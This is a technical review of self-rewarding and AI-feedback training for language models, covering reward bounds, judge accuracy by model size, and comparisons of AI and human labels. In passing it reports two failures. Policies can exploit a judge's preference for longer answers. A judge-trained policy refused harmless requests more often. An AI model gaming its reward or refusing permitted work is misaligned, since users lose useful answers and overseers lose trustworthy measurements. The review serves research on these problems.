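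shortfall after reinforcement learning ≤ H × fit error

The bound grows with the square of the response length because mistakes compound. An early mistake leads an imitator into text unlike anything the expert wrote, where it makes more mistakes. If the bound grows only in proportion to length, then for a 1,000-token response it falls from a million times the fit error to a thousand times.

Both bounds are loose upper limits, so a thousandfold drop in the bound does not mean a thousandfold drop in actual errors. The proof gives each token a reward between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1,000 on a 1,000-token response. The first bound is therefore informative only if the fit error is below about 0.001, and the second only if it is below about 1. Because the fit error is a maximum, a single rare word whose probability is wrong by a factor of three pushes it above 1.

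The proof also assumes that the expert is optimal for the true reward, apart from the randomness that the entropy bonus encourages. Such an expert writes better responses more often, so the most probable response to a prompt is also the best one, and sharpening must help. Text collected from the web was not written by such an expert. The assumption is more plausible for a model fine-tuned on carefully chosen answers, but even there an answer may be common only because it is easy to write.

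Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The gain was 10.7 points on Minerva but only 1.4 on the competition problems of AIME 2024. In an example from Li and colleagues, the original model fails to solve a problem and drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution, so some of the gain may come from tidier output.

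### When training returns the starting policy

Since the endogenous reward is constructed so that the original model is already optimal under an entropy bonus, training with the same bonus should change nothing. The algebra confirms this. If the new bonus has weight τ, the exact solution is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(α/τ)

When τ equals α, the exponent is 1 and training returns the starting policy. A smaller τ sharpens the policy, and a larger one makes it more random. Li and colleagues' theorem about the improved policy drops the bonus, which puts all the probability on the most probable response. The improvement therefore depends on regularising the new policy less than the theory assumes for the expert.

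A KL penalty has a different effect because it pulls the policy towards its starting point, not towards randomness. With a KL penalty of any finite weight, the exact solution is sharper than the starting policy. Li and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in their experiment, which gives an exponent of 101 when α is 1. In the exact solution, a response that started out 10% more probable than another becomes about 15,000 times as probable. Actual training stops well short of this solution, which is close to a policy that always gives the same answer.

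### Triviality bias

Users may want the same confident answer every time to a maths problem, but usually not in creative writing. Suppose a user asks for the first line of a story, and the policy can write either a stock opening or a fresh one, each ten tokens long. The stock line averages a log-probability of −0.5 per token, for a total of −5, and the fresh line averages −1.5, for a total of −15. The policy therefore already writes the stock line about 22,000 times as often, and training with log-probability as the reward and β = 1 squares that ratio to nearly 500 million.

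Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this triviality bias in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. In a study by He and colleagues, a reward based on the total probability of a response led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Averaging over tokens does not cure the bias, as rewards that did so led to repetition.

Wang and colleagues' correction uses two versions of a model, a generalist and a specialist made by fine-tuning the generalist on good writing. The reward for each token is

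log P_s + k × (1 − P_s)^λ × log(P_s / P_g)

where P_s and P_g are the specialist's and generalist's probabilities for the token, and k and λ are positive settings. The last factor is large for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The middle factor shrinks the correction for tokens that the specialist finds obvious. Take k = λ = 1. If both models give "the" a probability of 90%, its reward is −0.11 and the correction is zero. If the specialist gives "brackish" 10% and the generalist 1%, the log-probability alone would be −2.30, but the correction adds 2.07 and the reward becomes −0.23. The unusual word now costs the policy very little.

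Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 7B model after fine-tuning it on writing. Its score on the literature and arts part of WritingBench rose from 63.1 to 64.6 with the plain endogenous reward and to 67.8 with the corrected one. For DeepWriter-8B, a model already trained for writing, the plain reward lowered the score on this part from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected reward raised it to 74.2. The correction also helped in mathematics. With the same pipeline, a 7B maths model's average score rose from 44.1 after fine-tuning to 48.9 with the plain reward and 50.2 with the corrected one.

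The plain reward also improved most of the writing scores, so moderate training on probability doesn't always ruin prose. But language models graded the writing, and they may share the policy's bias toward familiar text. The method also relies on outside data, even though it has no judge. The specialist learns from selected good writing, and during reinforcement learning Wang and colleagues add a reference answer from the dataset to each group of sampled responses. The reference raises the group's average score, which penalises bland responses that fall below that average.

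### Implicit and explicit reward models

The ratio in Wang and colleagues' correction resembles an older idea, the implicit reward model. It scores a response by how much training has raised its log-probability:

reward = β × log(P_trained / P_original)

An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind of preference model, which scores the network's internal representation of a response. Developers can train explicit and implicit reward models from the same starting model, using the same comparisons and loss, but earlier studies found that implicit ones tend to rank unfamiliar responses less accurately.

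Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to one proposed explanation for its poor performance. They trained 1B models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, and are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but couldn't write a single correct one.

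Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit model's dependence on exact wording. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when training makes "I agree" more likely, it can make "Absolutely" less likely, even though the two mean the same thing. An explicit model learns from internal representations, which are often similar for sentences with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it has not seen in training, while an explicit model can generalise to them.

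They also trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong paraphrases. In more realistic tests with six models of 1B to 8B parameters, explicit models again did better on paraphrased and translated responses. Implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics or code.

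The result does not apply directly to the endogenous reward, which requires no training on comparisons, but both rewards depend on the exact tokens of a response. A judge that answers a question about the response has worked better in experiments. Razin and colleagues found that models using the probability of "Yes" as the reward shared the advantages of explicit reward models. On arithmetic puzzles, He and colleagues found that a model's check of its own answers was a much better reward than its confidence in them. A model may therefore learn more from a judging prompt than theorems about log-probability suggest, but none of these papers proves a comparable guarantee for such prompts.

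### Repeated rounds of self-rewarding

Li and colleagues argue that a second round of training on the endogenous reward would achieve nothing, because the policy is already optimal for its own reward. That is true if the first round reaches the optimum. With a KL penalty, each round stops short of it, so the next round can sharpen the policy further, though it never changes the order of the answers. In the example with answers at 60% and 40%, three exact rounds at β = 1 raise the first answer's probability to 69%, 84% and then 96%.

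Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analysed such rounds when each uses a limited number of samples. In every round the policy writes n pairs of responses, scores them by log-probability and trains on the differences, with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Failure means that the final policy gives its own favourite response a probability of at most 1 − δ, for some chosen δ. After T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the failure rate by

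1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ is the starting policy's coverage coefficient, c is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The proof assumes that c and γ are positive and that the class of models being trained includes each round's ideal solution.

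Fu and colleagues also proved that a single round can fail badly from a poor start. If the top token's probability never exceeds 90%, κ is at least 38,000 for 100-token responses, and in the worst case one round is unreliable unless n is much larger than that. They conclude that iteration solves this problem because the term with κ shrinks exponentially as T grows. The theorem predicts fast early gains followed by a plateau, which matches several published self-training runs.

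The definition of c undermines that conclusion. Because c is defined over every round, including the start, κ cannot be larger than 1/c. The second term in the brackets is then never larger than the first, so any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound. Defining c over only the later rounds would make the exponential term matter, but the theorem would then assume the confidence that the rounds are supposed to produce.

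The theorem also concerns confidence, not correctness. A policy that, for each question, gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time counts as a success for any δ above 0.01. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising models for self-consistency, similarly describes RLAIF with a self-judge as training that brings a model's answers into line with its own evaluations. Whether this improves the answers depends on how good the evaluations are.

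### The solver-verifier gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict how far self-improvement will go. They track two quantities during training. Solver uncertainty is the average negative log-probability of a response the model samples. Verifier uncertainty is the same average for a response the model selects from N samples. To select it, the model discards the samples it scores poorly and picks the one with the highest length-adjusted probability from the rest. The model then trains on the selected responses.

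Sun and colleagues assume that the gap between the two drives the improvement, much as potential energy drives motion in physics. Both uncertainties fall at a rate that depends on the gap, and the solver's falls faster, by a factor of a compared with the verifier's b. With a linear approximation, the gap shrinks exponentially towards a final value, and

total fall in solver uncertainty = a/(a − b) × (starting gap − final gap)

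Suppose the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 60, the gap settles at 10, and a is three times b. The gap shrinks by 30, so the solver falls by 1.5 × 30 = 45, to 55, and the verifier falls by 15, to 45. A developer could fit the curve to the first few epochs (passes through the training prompts) and estimate when training will stop producing gains.

Exponential curves fitted ten epochs of training on Phi-4-mini well, explaining over 90% of the variation. This is only modest support for the theory, because many processes that level off look exponential over ten points. Part of the gap is also built into the measurement, since the verifier selects for low uncertainty. Oddly, the formula also implies that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. If the solver in the example had started at 110 with the verifier still at 60, the larger gap would have brought it to 50, a better result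 than in the original example.

The theoretical model also predicts that a fixed amount of help from a stronger model is equally useful at any stage. When Sun and colleagues added answers from DeepSeek-V3 early, evenly or late, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the MATH training problems varied by only 0.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy varied by 2.2 points and was highest with early help, so timing may matter for some models.

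### What the theory implies about size

A larger number of parameters does not directly improve the guarantee in any of these results. Li and colleagues' bounds depend on how closely the model matches a good expert. Huang and colleagues' bounds depend on how often the model already writes the answer it rates highest, and Sun and colleagues' forecast depends on how much better it is at selecting answers than at writing them. Larger models usually predict text more accurately, which should help them match a good expert and may help them write their highest-rated answer more often. The gap between selecting and writing could grow or shrink with size, because a larger model may improve at writing as fast as it improves at judging. Earlier training can also reduce this gap. When Sun and colleagues compared 1B models at different stages of training, a model that had already undergone reinforcement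 learning improved much more slowly than one that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning.

When the theoretical guarantees depend on the size of the model class, they get weaker as the class grows. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the number of samples required grows with the logarithm of the number of models in the class. In a simplified linear version of Fu and colleagues' analysis, the bound grows with the number of features raised to the power of 1.5. Fu and colleagues show that this dependence nearly disappears if most of the variation lies in a few directions. They suggest, but don't prove, that larger models learn such representations.

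In one case from experiments by He and colleagues, the type of model mattered more than its size. With majority voting as the reward, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200.

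## Tests of judging ability across model sizes

The theory of self-improvement does not establish whether larger models are better judges. Researchers can test this without reinforcement learning by comparing how accurately models of different sizes judge the same labelled pairs of responses. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a difference in accuracy too large to be chance must come from the judges.

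Inconsistent labels limit how high a judge can score. If the labellers would change a quarter of their labels on a second reading, even a perfect judge would agree with the labels only about 75% of the time. A rise from 66% to 68% could then be a larger improvement than it looks.

The test also doesn't measure what happens in training, when the policy changes its responses in whatever way raises its score. For example, one judge might err on 10 of 100 pairs, always because the worse response was longer, while another errs on 20 pairs that have nothing in common. The first judge scores 90% and the second 80%, but a policy can exploit the first by writing longer answers, whereas the second judge's errors give it no such pattern to exploit.

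### Anthropic's tests from 13M to 52B parameters

Anthropic ran several early tests on a series of seven language models, each about four times the size of the one before. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used the series to compare two kinds of judge, an ordinary preference model and an imitation model. The imitation model learned only to reproduce good responses, and then chose between two responses by their average log-probability per token, which makes it closely related to the endogenous reward.

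Preference models were much more accurate than imitation models on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarizing an article, and their lead often grew with model size. The two did about equally well when a response was simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. Askell and colleagues noted that their models had already seen a lot of Python in pretraining, which made imitation hard to beat on code. Still, the results suggest that a large model's own probabilities are less reliable for judging open-ended writing than for judging code.

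In the coding test, a judge had to pick the best of several programs written by a model of its own size. With some preference models, the chosen program got worse as the number of candidates grew, which is the usual risk in best-of-N sampling.

Larger preference models also gained more from extra data. Askell and colleagues first trained some preference models on millions of public comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, then trained them on the task itself. When the task-specific data was only 500 pairs, the earlier training significantly improved models above about 1B parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the preference model's ability, but Razin and colleagues' later proof about accuracy and teaching shows that this can't hold in general.

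In April 2022, Bai and colleagues trained preference models of the same seven sizes on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Each fourfold increase in model size added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. More training data had a similar effect. The trends were cleaner for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the mixture, and on a dataset of human-rated summaries, accuracy followed no simple pattern.

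Larger preference models were also better at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa, because the more helpful answer to a harmful request is usually the more harmful one. As the models grew, their accuracy on both improved and depended less on the proportions of the two in the training data.

Accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues gave three likely reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores. In RLAIF, judging therefore gets harder as the policy improves, so accuracy measured on the starting policy's responses probably overstates how accurate the judge will be later.

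### The 438-comparison test

Askell and colleagues wrote 221 pairs of responses to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues' preference model chose the better response in 86% of them, while a Google team had reported a mean human score of 75%. The preference model's three most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst, it strongly favoured a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors over a response in which the assistant admitted that it didn't know. It may have made this mistake because it was trained only on text from models, whereas people wrote these responses.

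By December 2022, Anthropic's models scored well over 90% on the 221 pairs, so Bai and colleagues added 217 harder pairs for the Constitutional AI paper. Most of these tested subtle harms, including cases where a harmless and helpful answer should be ranked above an evasive one. They used all 438 pairs to compare preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better.

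The language models became more accurate with size. Writing out their reasoning first helped the larger ones significantly, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly further. Bai and colleagues judged from the trend that language models larger than 52B would match the preference models trained on human labels. This was the main evidence they gave for trusting an AI labeller to judge harmlessness. Lee and colleagues later found that larger PaLM 2 labellers also agreed with people more often.

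The test had only 438 pairs, however, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is too wide to separate judges of nearly equal ability. Anthropic's researchers decided which responses were better, and their standards differed from other people's. On about 320 pairs from the April 2022 data, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices. Learning from many workers probably averaged out some of their individual mistakes.

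### Calibration and self-evaluation

RLAIF can use a labeller's probabilities as soft labels, so it matters whether those probabilities are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this with Anthropic models of 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters on multiple-choice questions. They sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. If a model averages 90% confidence in a group and gets 70% of those answers right, the gap is 20 points.

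The average gap shrank as the models grew and when the prompt included solved examples. A larger labeller should therefore give better soft labels as well as more accurate choices, at least on questions with a right answer. But Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. A developer therefore still has to check a labeller's probabilities on a task where it is known to be accurate.

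When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the options with "none of the above", the models' accuracy and calibration both dropped significantly. A labeller in RLAIF may face a similar difficulty when both responses are bad, and the usual (A) or (B) format doesn't let it reject both.

Models trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated, but adjusting their temperature, which divides all differences in log-probability by the same number, largely fixed this. Dividing by 2.5, for example, turns a label of 0.97 into 0.80 and a label of 0.73 into 0.60. The clamp that Anthropic used for Constitutional AI would turn both labels into 0.60.

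Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer questions in trivia, arithmetic and coding, and then estimate the probability that each of their own answers was correct. Models tended to find their own answers plausible, which made judging them harder than judging someone else's. Seeing several of their other attempts at the same question helped. Larger models did better on most measures, and Kadavath and colleagues suggested from this trend that verification improves faster than generation as models grow.

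If that is right, the gap that Sun and colleagues' theory depends on widens with model size. But this experiment did not hold the responses fixed. A larger model answers more questions correctly and makes different mistakes, which could be easier or harder to spot than a small model's, so the trend combines changes in the judge with changes in the responses being judged.

### Where larger preference models improve

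Later experiments used far more data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters, using about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as the better one. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on other datasets during training.

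- **Misleading answers.** Some pairs set a good response against a well-written one that contained a planted error or missed the point. The loss fell steadily at all three sizes.
- **Checkable answers.** Six tests covered coding, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions. The 1.5B model improved on none of them. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest. The 72B model improved on all six.
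- **Matters of taste.** Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, trained annotators and GPT-4 had labelled these pairs. More training brought no lasting improvement at any size, and the 72B model did about as well as the 7B model.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the failure on matters of taste to style. Early in training, a model picked the winning answer in 82% of StackExchange pairs where the longer one had won, but in only 57% where the shorter one had. Further training improved its accuracy on the second group without reducing it on the first, and larger models relied less on length. Many Chatbot Arena voters favour long, heavily formatted answers, as does GPT-4. A judge that stops rewarding length can therefore score worse against their preferences even if it has improved by another standard.

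To correct for this, Wang and colleagues predicted each label from the gap between the judge's scores and from the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. This gives every judge the same chance to benefit from style. With the correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the human labels, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's. Longer training still did not help, and the team did not determine why.

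They also trained the 7B and 72B models on ordinary preference datasets, without the StackExchange stage. The table gives accuracy, corrected for style, after training on the smallest and the largest of three datasets.

| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6% | 70.2% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 70.7% | 72.8% | 76.6% | 87.8% |
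| Coding (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2% | 70.5% | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.3% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Misleading answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 87.9% |
| Human votes (Chatbot Arena) | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| Helpfulness (RMB) | 74.3% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 60.5% |

With 800,000 pairs, the tenfold increase in model size added 11 points on general knowledge and mathematics but only 2 on human votes. Judging a factual answer often requires factual knowledge, and larger models have learned more of it. There is no comparable body of knowledge for predicting which of two sound answers a stranger will prefer.

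Harmlessness is an important exception, since it is what Anthropic first used AI labels for. Wang and colleagues trained both models on each of three datasets, with and without the StackExchange stage, and the 72B model did worse than the 7B model in all six versions. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for this test, so the larger model may match GPT-4's standards less closely without being worse at recognising harm. Training data had a bigger effect than size. The 7B model was 10 points less accurate after training on the largest dataset than on the smallest.

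A large model also needs enough comparisons to learn from. When trained on 7,000 pairs, the 72B model was slightly worse than the 7B model at judging code. When the 7B model went through the StackExchange stage first, its accuracy rose to 73.6% on coding and 76.0% on mathematics, higher than the 72B model's accuracy without that stage. A developer with few labels may gain more from public votes than from a model ten times the size.

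Scores depended on which site those votes came from. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, 7B models scored 84.4% on the RewardBench benchmark after training on StackExchange, 77.0% after Reddit and 69.0% after Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, so a lot of what the model learned about good answers carried over to other subjects.

In another experiment, the judges chose the best of 256 responses from a 7B policy. On Arena-Hard, in which a language model grades the chosen responses, the 72B judge chose clearly better responses than the 7B judge. On AlpacaEval, a similar test, scores mostly followed response length until Wang and colleagues corrected for it.

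### POLAR's power law

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a much smoother trend for POLAR, a method that begins without preference labels. One language model continues a text twice, and another continues it once. POLAR learns to score the two continuations from the same model higher than two from different models. It then learns from 150,000 human-ranked examples to score a response by comparing it with a reference response.

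Dou and colleagues trained five models of 50M to 1B parameters on the first task. Their loss on held-out data closely followed

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. The fit explains about 99% of the variation, but the exponent is small. A model ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower, and if the curve continued indefinitely, halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters. For computing power the exponent is −0.0342, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%.

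This loss measures how well a model recognises that two texts have the same source, without using people's preferences. A 1.8B model agreed with human rankings 66% of the time on average after the first stage and 74% after the second. The finished 1.8B and 7B models were about equally accurate, although the 7B model had trained on nearly four times as much data. They scored 79.8% and 81.0% on science and technology questions, and both scored 85.5% on creative writing. A power law in the loss therefore does not imply a similar gain in accuracy.

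The 7B model also beat a 72B WorldPM model by an average of 5.8 points, so a change of training method can outweigh a tenfold difference in size. The comparison somewhat favoured POLAR, because its judges were trained to use a reference, which in this test was the highest-ranked response. Dou and colleagues also tested the other judges with the reference and counted whichever result was better, but those judges had not been trained to use one.

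A reference can also tie the score to its own wording. In one example, the question was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". A correct answer worded almost the same as the reference scored −1.3, a correct answer that counted the letters one by one scored −6.5, and a wrong answer scored −9.5.

Dou and colleagues then trained four policies with each judge and tested them on 20 benchmarks. All four policies averaged higher when trained with the 7B judge. The difference was only about 0.6 points for two of them, but 1.9 for a 32B policy and 3.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The preference test had shown almost no difference between the judges. It also didn't reveal the value of POLAR's first stage, since judges that skipped this stage scored competitively on the test but trained clearly worse policies.

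### A stronger judge for a robot

In the robotics paper *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) asked whether stronger models could make up for the weaknesses of two ways of building a reward. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail with the hammer's head. They trained policies, so their results are success rates rather than accuracies on a fixed set.

In one setup, a language model wrote programs that computed a reward from the positions of the objects. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 raised the success rate from 54.0% to 54.7%, at nine times the cost. This is weak evidence about judging ability, because the stronger model only wrote the programs. In the other setup, a model that can read images compared pairs of short video clips, and a small network learned a reward from its choices. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the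 success rate from 49.3% to 62.6%, at six times the cost. The stronger judge helped, but Google does not publish the sizes of these models, and each figure averages only three runs.

Combining the two rewards had a much larger effect. With the cheaper models in both roles, the success rate was 97.3%, at about a fifth of the cost of the stronger video judge. Ni and colleagues also found that the judge's labels improved when it saw more of each attempt. Across ten tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the attempt that had made more progress in 51.5% of cases when it compared videos and in 41.6% when it compared single images. The share of wrong choices stayed at about 15%, and most of the difference came from cases in which it had given no preference when comparing single images.

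Among open models, parameter count was a poor predictor of judging ability. With the combined reward, labels from Qwen3-VL (8B parameters) led to a success rate of 88.7% on the hammer task, compared with 98.0% for labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Video-LLaVA, an older model of similar size (7B), could not follow the instructions or interpret the videos well enough to supply usable labels.

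## Training runs that compare human, large-model and small-model labels

A labeller that agrees with people more often should train a better policy, but only a training run can show whether it does. In September 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google released the first direct comparison of human and AI labels, and they also tested a labeller no larger than the policy.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

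The experiment covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, the researchers took response pairs that people had already labelled, about 92,000 for summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of dialogue, and had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one preference model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as the baseline, a control that Anthropic's earlier comparison lacked.

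Three human raters ranked the responses to each prompt. The table includes two more experiments on summaries, which used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge.

| Comparison | Share of wins | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels against baseline | 63% | 61% |
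| Helpfulness: human labels against baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Summaries: small labeller against baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries: direct scoring against baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Summaries: direct scoring against small labeller | 60% | 56% |

Correcting for length matters because people often prefer longer summaries. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance of a win from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. The correction removed more than half of the trained policies' lead on summaries, but AI and human labels stayed about equal. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful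 improvement after the correction.

For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately. They rated 64% of the baseline's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. This is the only task where AI labels clearly did better, possibly because of differences in the instructions. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, while Lee and colleagues wrote their own prompt for the AI labeller, so the AI labels may have matched the raters' question more closely.

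In these three tasks, the more accurate preference models did not train better policies. On held-out human labels, the models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels, at 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. This is partly because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. Still, the policies performed about equally well on summaries and helpfulness, and the policy trained with AI labels was more harmless.

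Lee and colleagues also trained a preference model on human and AI labels combined. The policy trained with this model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Changing the labels can affect one behaviour without clearly affecting a related one. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared two sets of labels for the same 443 pairs, one from a judge and one that a fixed rule derived from recorded attributes. The policy trained on the judge's labels refused harmless requests about 5 percentage points more often than the policy trained on the rule's labels, with no clear difference in how often they refused toxic ones. On harmless requests, 71% of the rule-trained policy's answers ran into the length limit, compared with 66% of the judge-trained policy's.

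### A labeller as small as the policy

PaLM 2 Large is much bigger than the Extra-Small policy it helped to train. To find out how much the size difference mattered, Lee and colleagues first measured how often labelling models of three sizes agreed with people about which of two summaries was better. They used pairs on which the people had been confident.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position chosen in both orders |
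|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |

The last column shows how often a labeller chose the same position before and after the two summaries swapped places. Extra-Small did this for more than half of the pairs, nearly always choosing the second position.

Although Extra-Small's labels were 15 points less accurate than Large's, the policy trained on them beat the baseline 68% of the time, against 71% for the policy trained on Large's labels. This difference is small and statistically unclear, since a gap this big would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if the two labellers were equally good (p = 0.07). After the length correction, both policies scored 59%.

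The 15-point gap had roughly halved by the time the policy started training. The preference model trained on Extra-Small's labels agreed with held-out human labels 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on Large's labels. Soft labels may explain this. Suppose the small labeller gives summary A a 20% chance of being better when A comes first and an 85% chance when it comes second. The average is 52.5%, which counts fully as a preference for A when measuring agreement. But the target score gap in training is only 0.1, so the preference model barely learns from it. Averaging the two orders turns many of a biased labeller's judgments into near-ties like this, which do little harm even when they favour the wrong summary.

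In a second experiment on label quality, Lee and colleagues labelled the summaries twice with PaLM 2 Large, once using a short prompt (76.1% agreement with people) and once using detailed instructions and written reasoning (78.0%). Raters preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. Against the baseline, the two policies won 67% and 63% of comparisons. A 2-point difference in label agreement therefore went with a 4-point difference in wins, whereas a 15-point difference in the earlier comparison had gone with a 3-point difference in wins.

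Noise in the ratings could account for much of this. The same recipe with detailed instructions scored 71% in the main experiment and 67% here. If one recipe can vary by 4 points between comparisons, a 3-point effect of labeller size is hard to detect, so Lee and colleagues' result doesn't show that the effect is zero. They warned that two policies were too few for a general conclusion about label quality.

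How the judge's feedback was used in training seems to have mattered at least as much as the judge's size. With direct scoring, in which the judge rates each new response during training, a policy trained with Extra-Small as the judge beat the baseline 74% of the time. Raters also preferred it to the policy trained on Extra-Small's labels in 60% of comparisons. For helpful dialogue, the policy trained with direct scoring beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. The policy trained on the large model's labels did slightly worse, at 63%.

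*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) also found that mid-sized models can provide good enough labels for reinforcement learning. Its labellers, Llama 2 chat models with 13B and 70B parameters, answered each question before criticising and comparing the two candidate answers. Training on labels from either model clearly improved the policies' benchmark results.

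### Gains over a weak baseline

All the win rates so far depend on the policy that training started from. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argued that many reported gains from RLAIF were due to poor demonstrations in the supervised stage. Open projects at the time often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preference labels from GPT-4. The preference stage could help simply because GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5.

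They tested this with about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and three recipes:

1. Fine-tune on GPT-3.5's answers to all the instructions.
2. Fine-tune on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of them, then train on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%.
3. Fine-tune on GPT-4's answers to all of them, with no preference training.

GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. For most base models, the second recipe beat the first by more than 10 percentage points. The third matched or beat the second for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, preference training added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

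The preference training here was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which many of the smaller studies use because it is cheap. DPO has no separate preference model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy's own implicit reward:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(P_new / P_start) for the preferred response − log(P_new / P_start) for the other])

Training lowers this loss by increasing the policy's probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, compared with the starting model. The policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so no judge scores the responses it generates as training changes it. Sharma and colleagues' experiment therefore tests AI labels but not the full reinforcement learning loop.

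They illustrated their explanation with a simulation of 100 possible actions. A strong teacher usually picked actions around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than training on preference labels for pairs of the student's actions. The student's samples contained almost no excellent actions to reinforce, even with perfect labels. Preference training could overtake imitation if the student sometimes chose actions better than the teacher's usual ones.

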